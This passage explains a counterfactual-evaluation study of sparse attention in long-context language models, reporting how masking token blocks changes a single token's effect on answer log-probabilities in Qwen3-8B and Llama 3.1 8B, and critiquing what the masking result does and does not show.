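An experimenter can also remove the paths that lead from tokens instead of replacing the tokens. Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, a study of sparse attention, which saves computation by ignoring some blocks of the text. They added three blocks of 128 tokens to each prompt. One contained the label of the right answer, one the label of a wrong answer, and one only filler. The wrong-answer block differed from the filler block in a single token, so exchanging them measured that token's effect on the gap between the log-probabilities of the wrong and right answers.

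In Qwen3-8B on a retrieval task, the token shifted the gap by an average of 4.48 logits with full attention. When attention skipped a quarter of the blocks, the effect was 4.09 logits. When Ren and colleagues prevented all attention between the wrong-answer block and the rest of the prompt, the effect fell to zero in all 1,536 trials, which covered 64 questions with different labels and block orders.

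This last result follows from the dependency graph. The block did not contain the answer position, so cutting it off left its tokens with no path to the output. The experiment confirms that the mask worked and that a token without a path has no effect. Ren and colleagues also take it as evidence that sparse attention weakens a block's influence by cutting its connections to other blocks. But they removed the direct connections to the answer position together with the indirect ones, so the result does not show which of them carried the influence. Cutting only the indirect connections would separate the two and test whether the direct path is enough.

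Other results from the same study show that fewer paths do not always mean less influence. On the retrieval task, ignoring a quarter of the blocks reduced the token's effect in Qwen3-8B by 0.31 logits in a matched comparison. Ignoring half increased it by 0.16, and ignoring three quarters by 0.93. Removing connections can only lower the number of paths from a token, so its absolute influence with a fixed smoothness constant cannot rise. The measured effect probably rose because attention weights add up to one and were divided among fewer blocks.

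This pattern did not hold generally. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect stayed below its full-attention value at all three levels on both tasks. On the second task, checking scientific claims, the effect in Qwen3-8B moved in the opposite direction, from 0.19 above the full-attention value to 0.08 below it. When Ren and colleagues used passages of real evidence instead of single labels, all eight estimates were below the full-attention value. None of their three planned tests for a uniform direction across models and tasks detected one.
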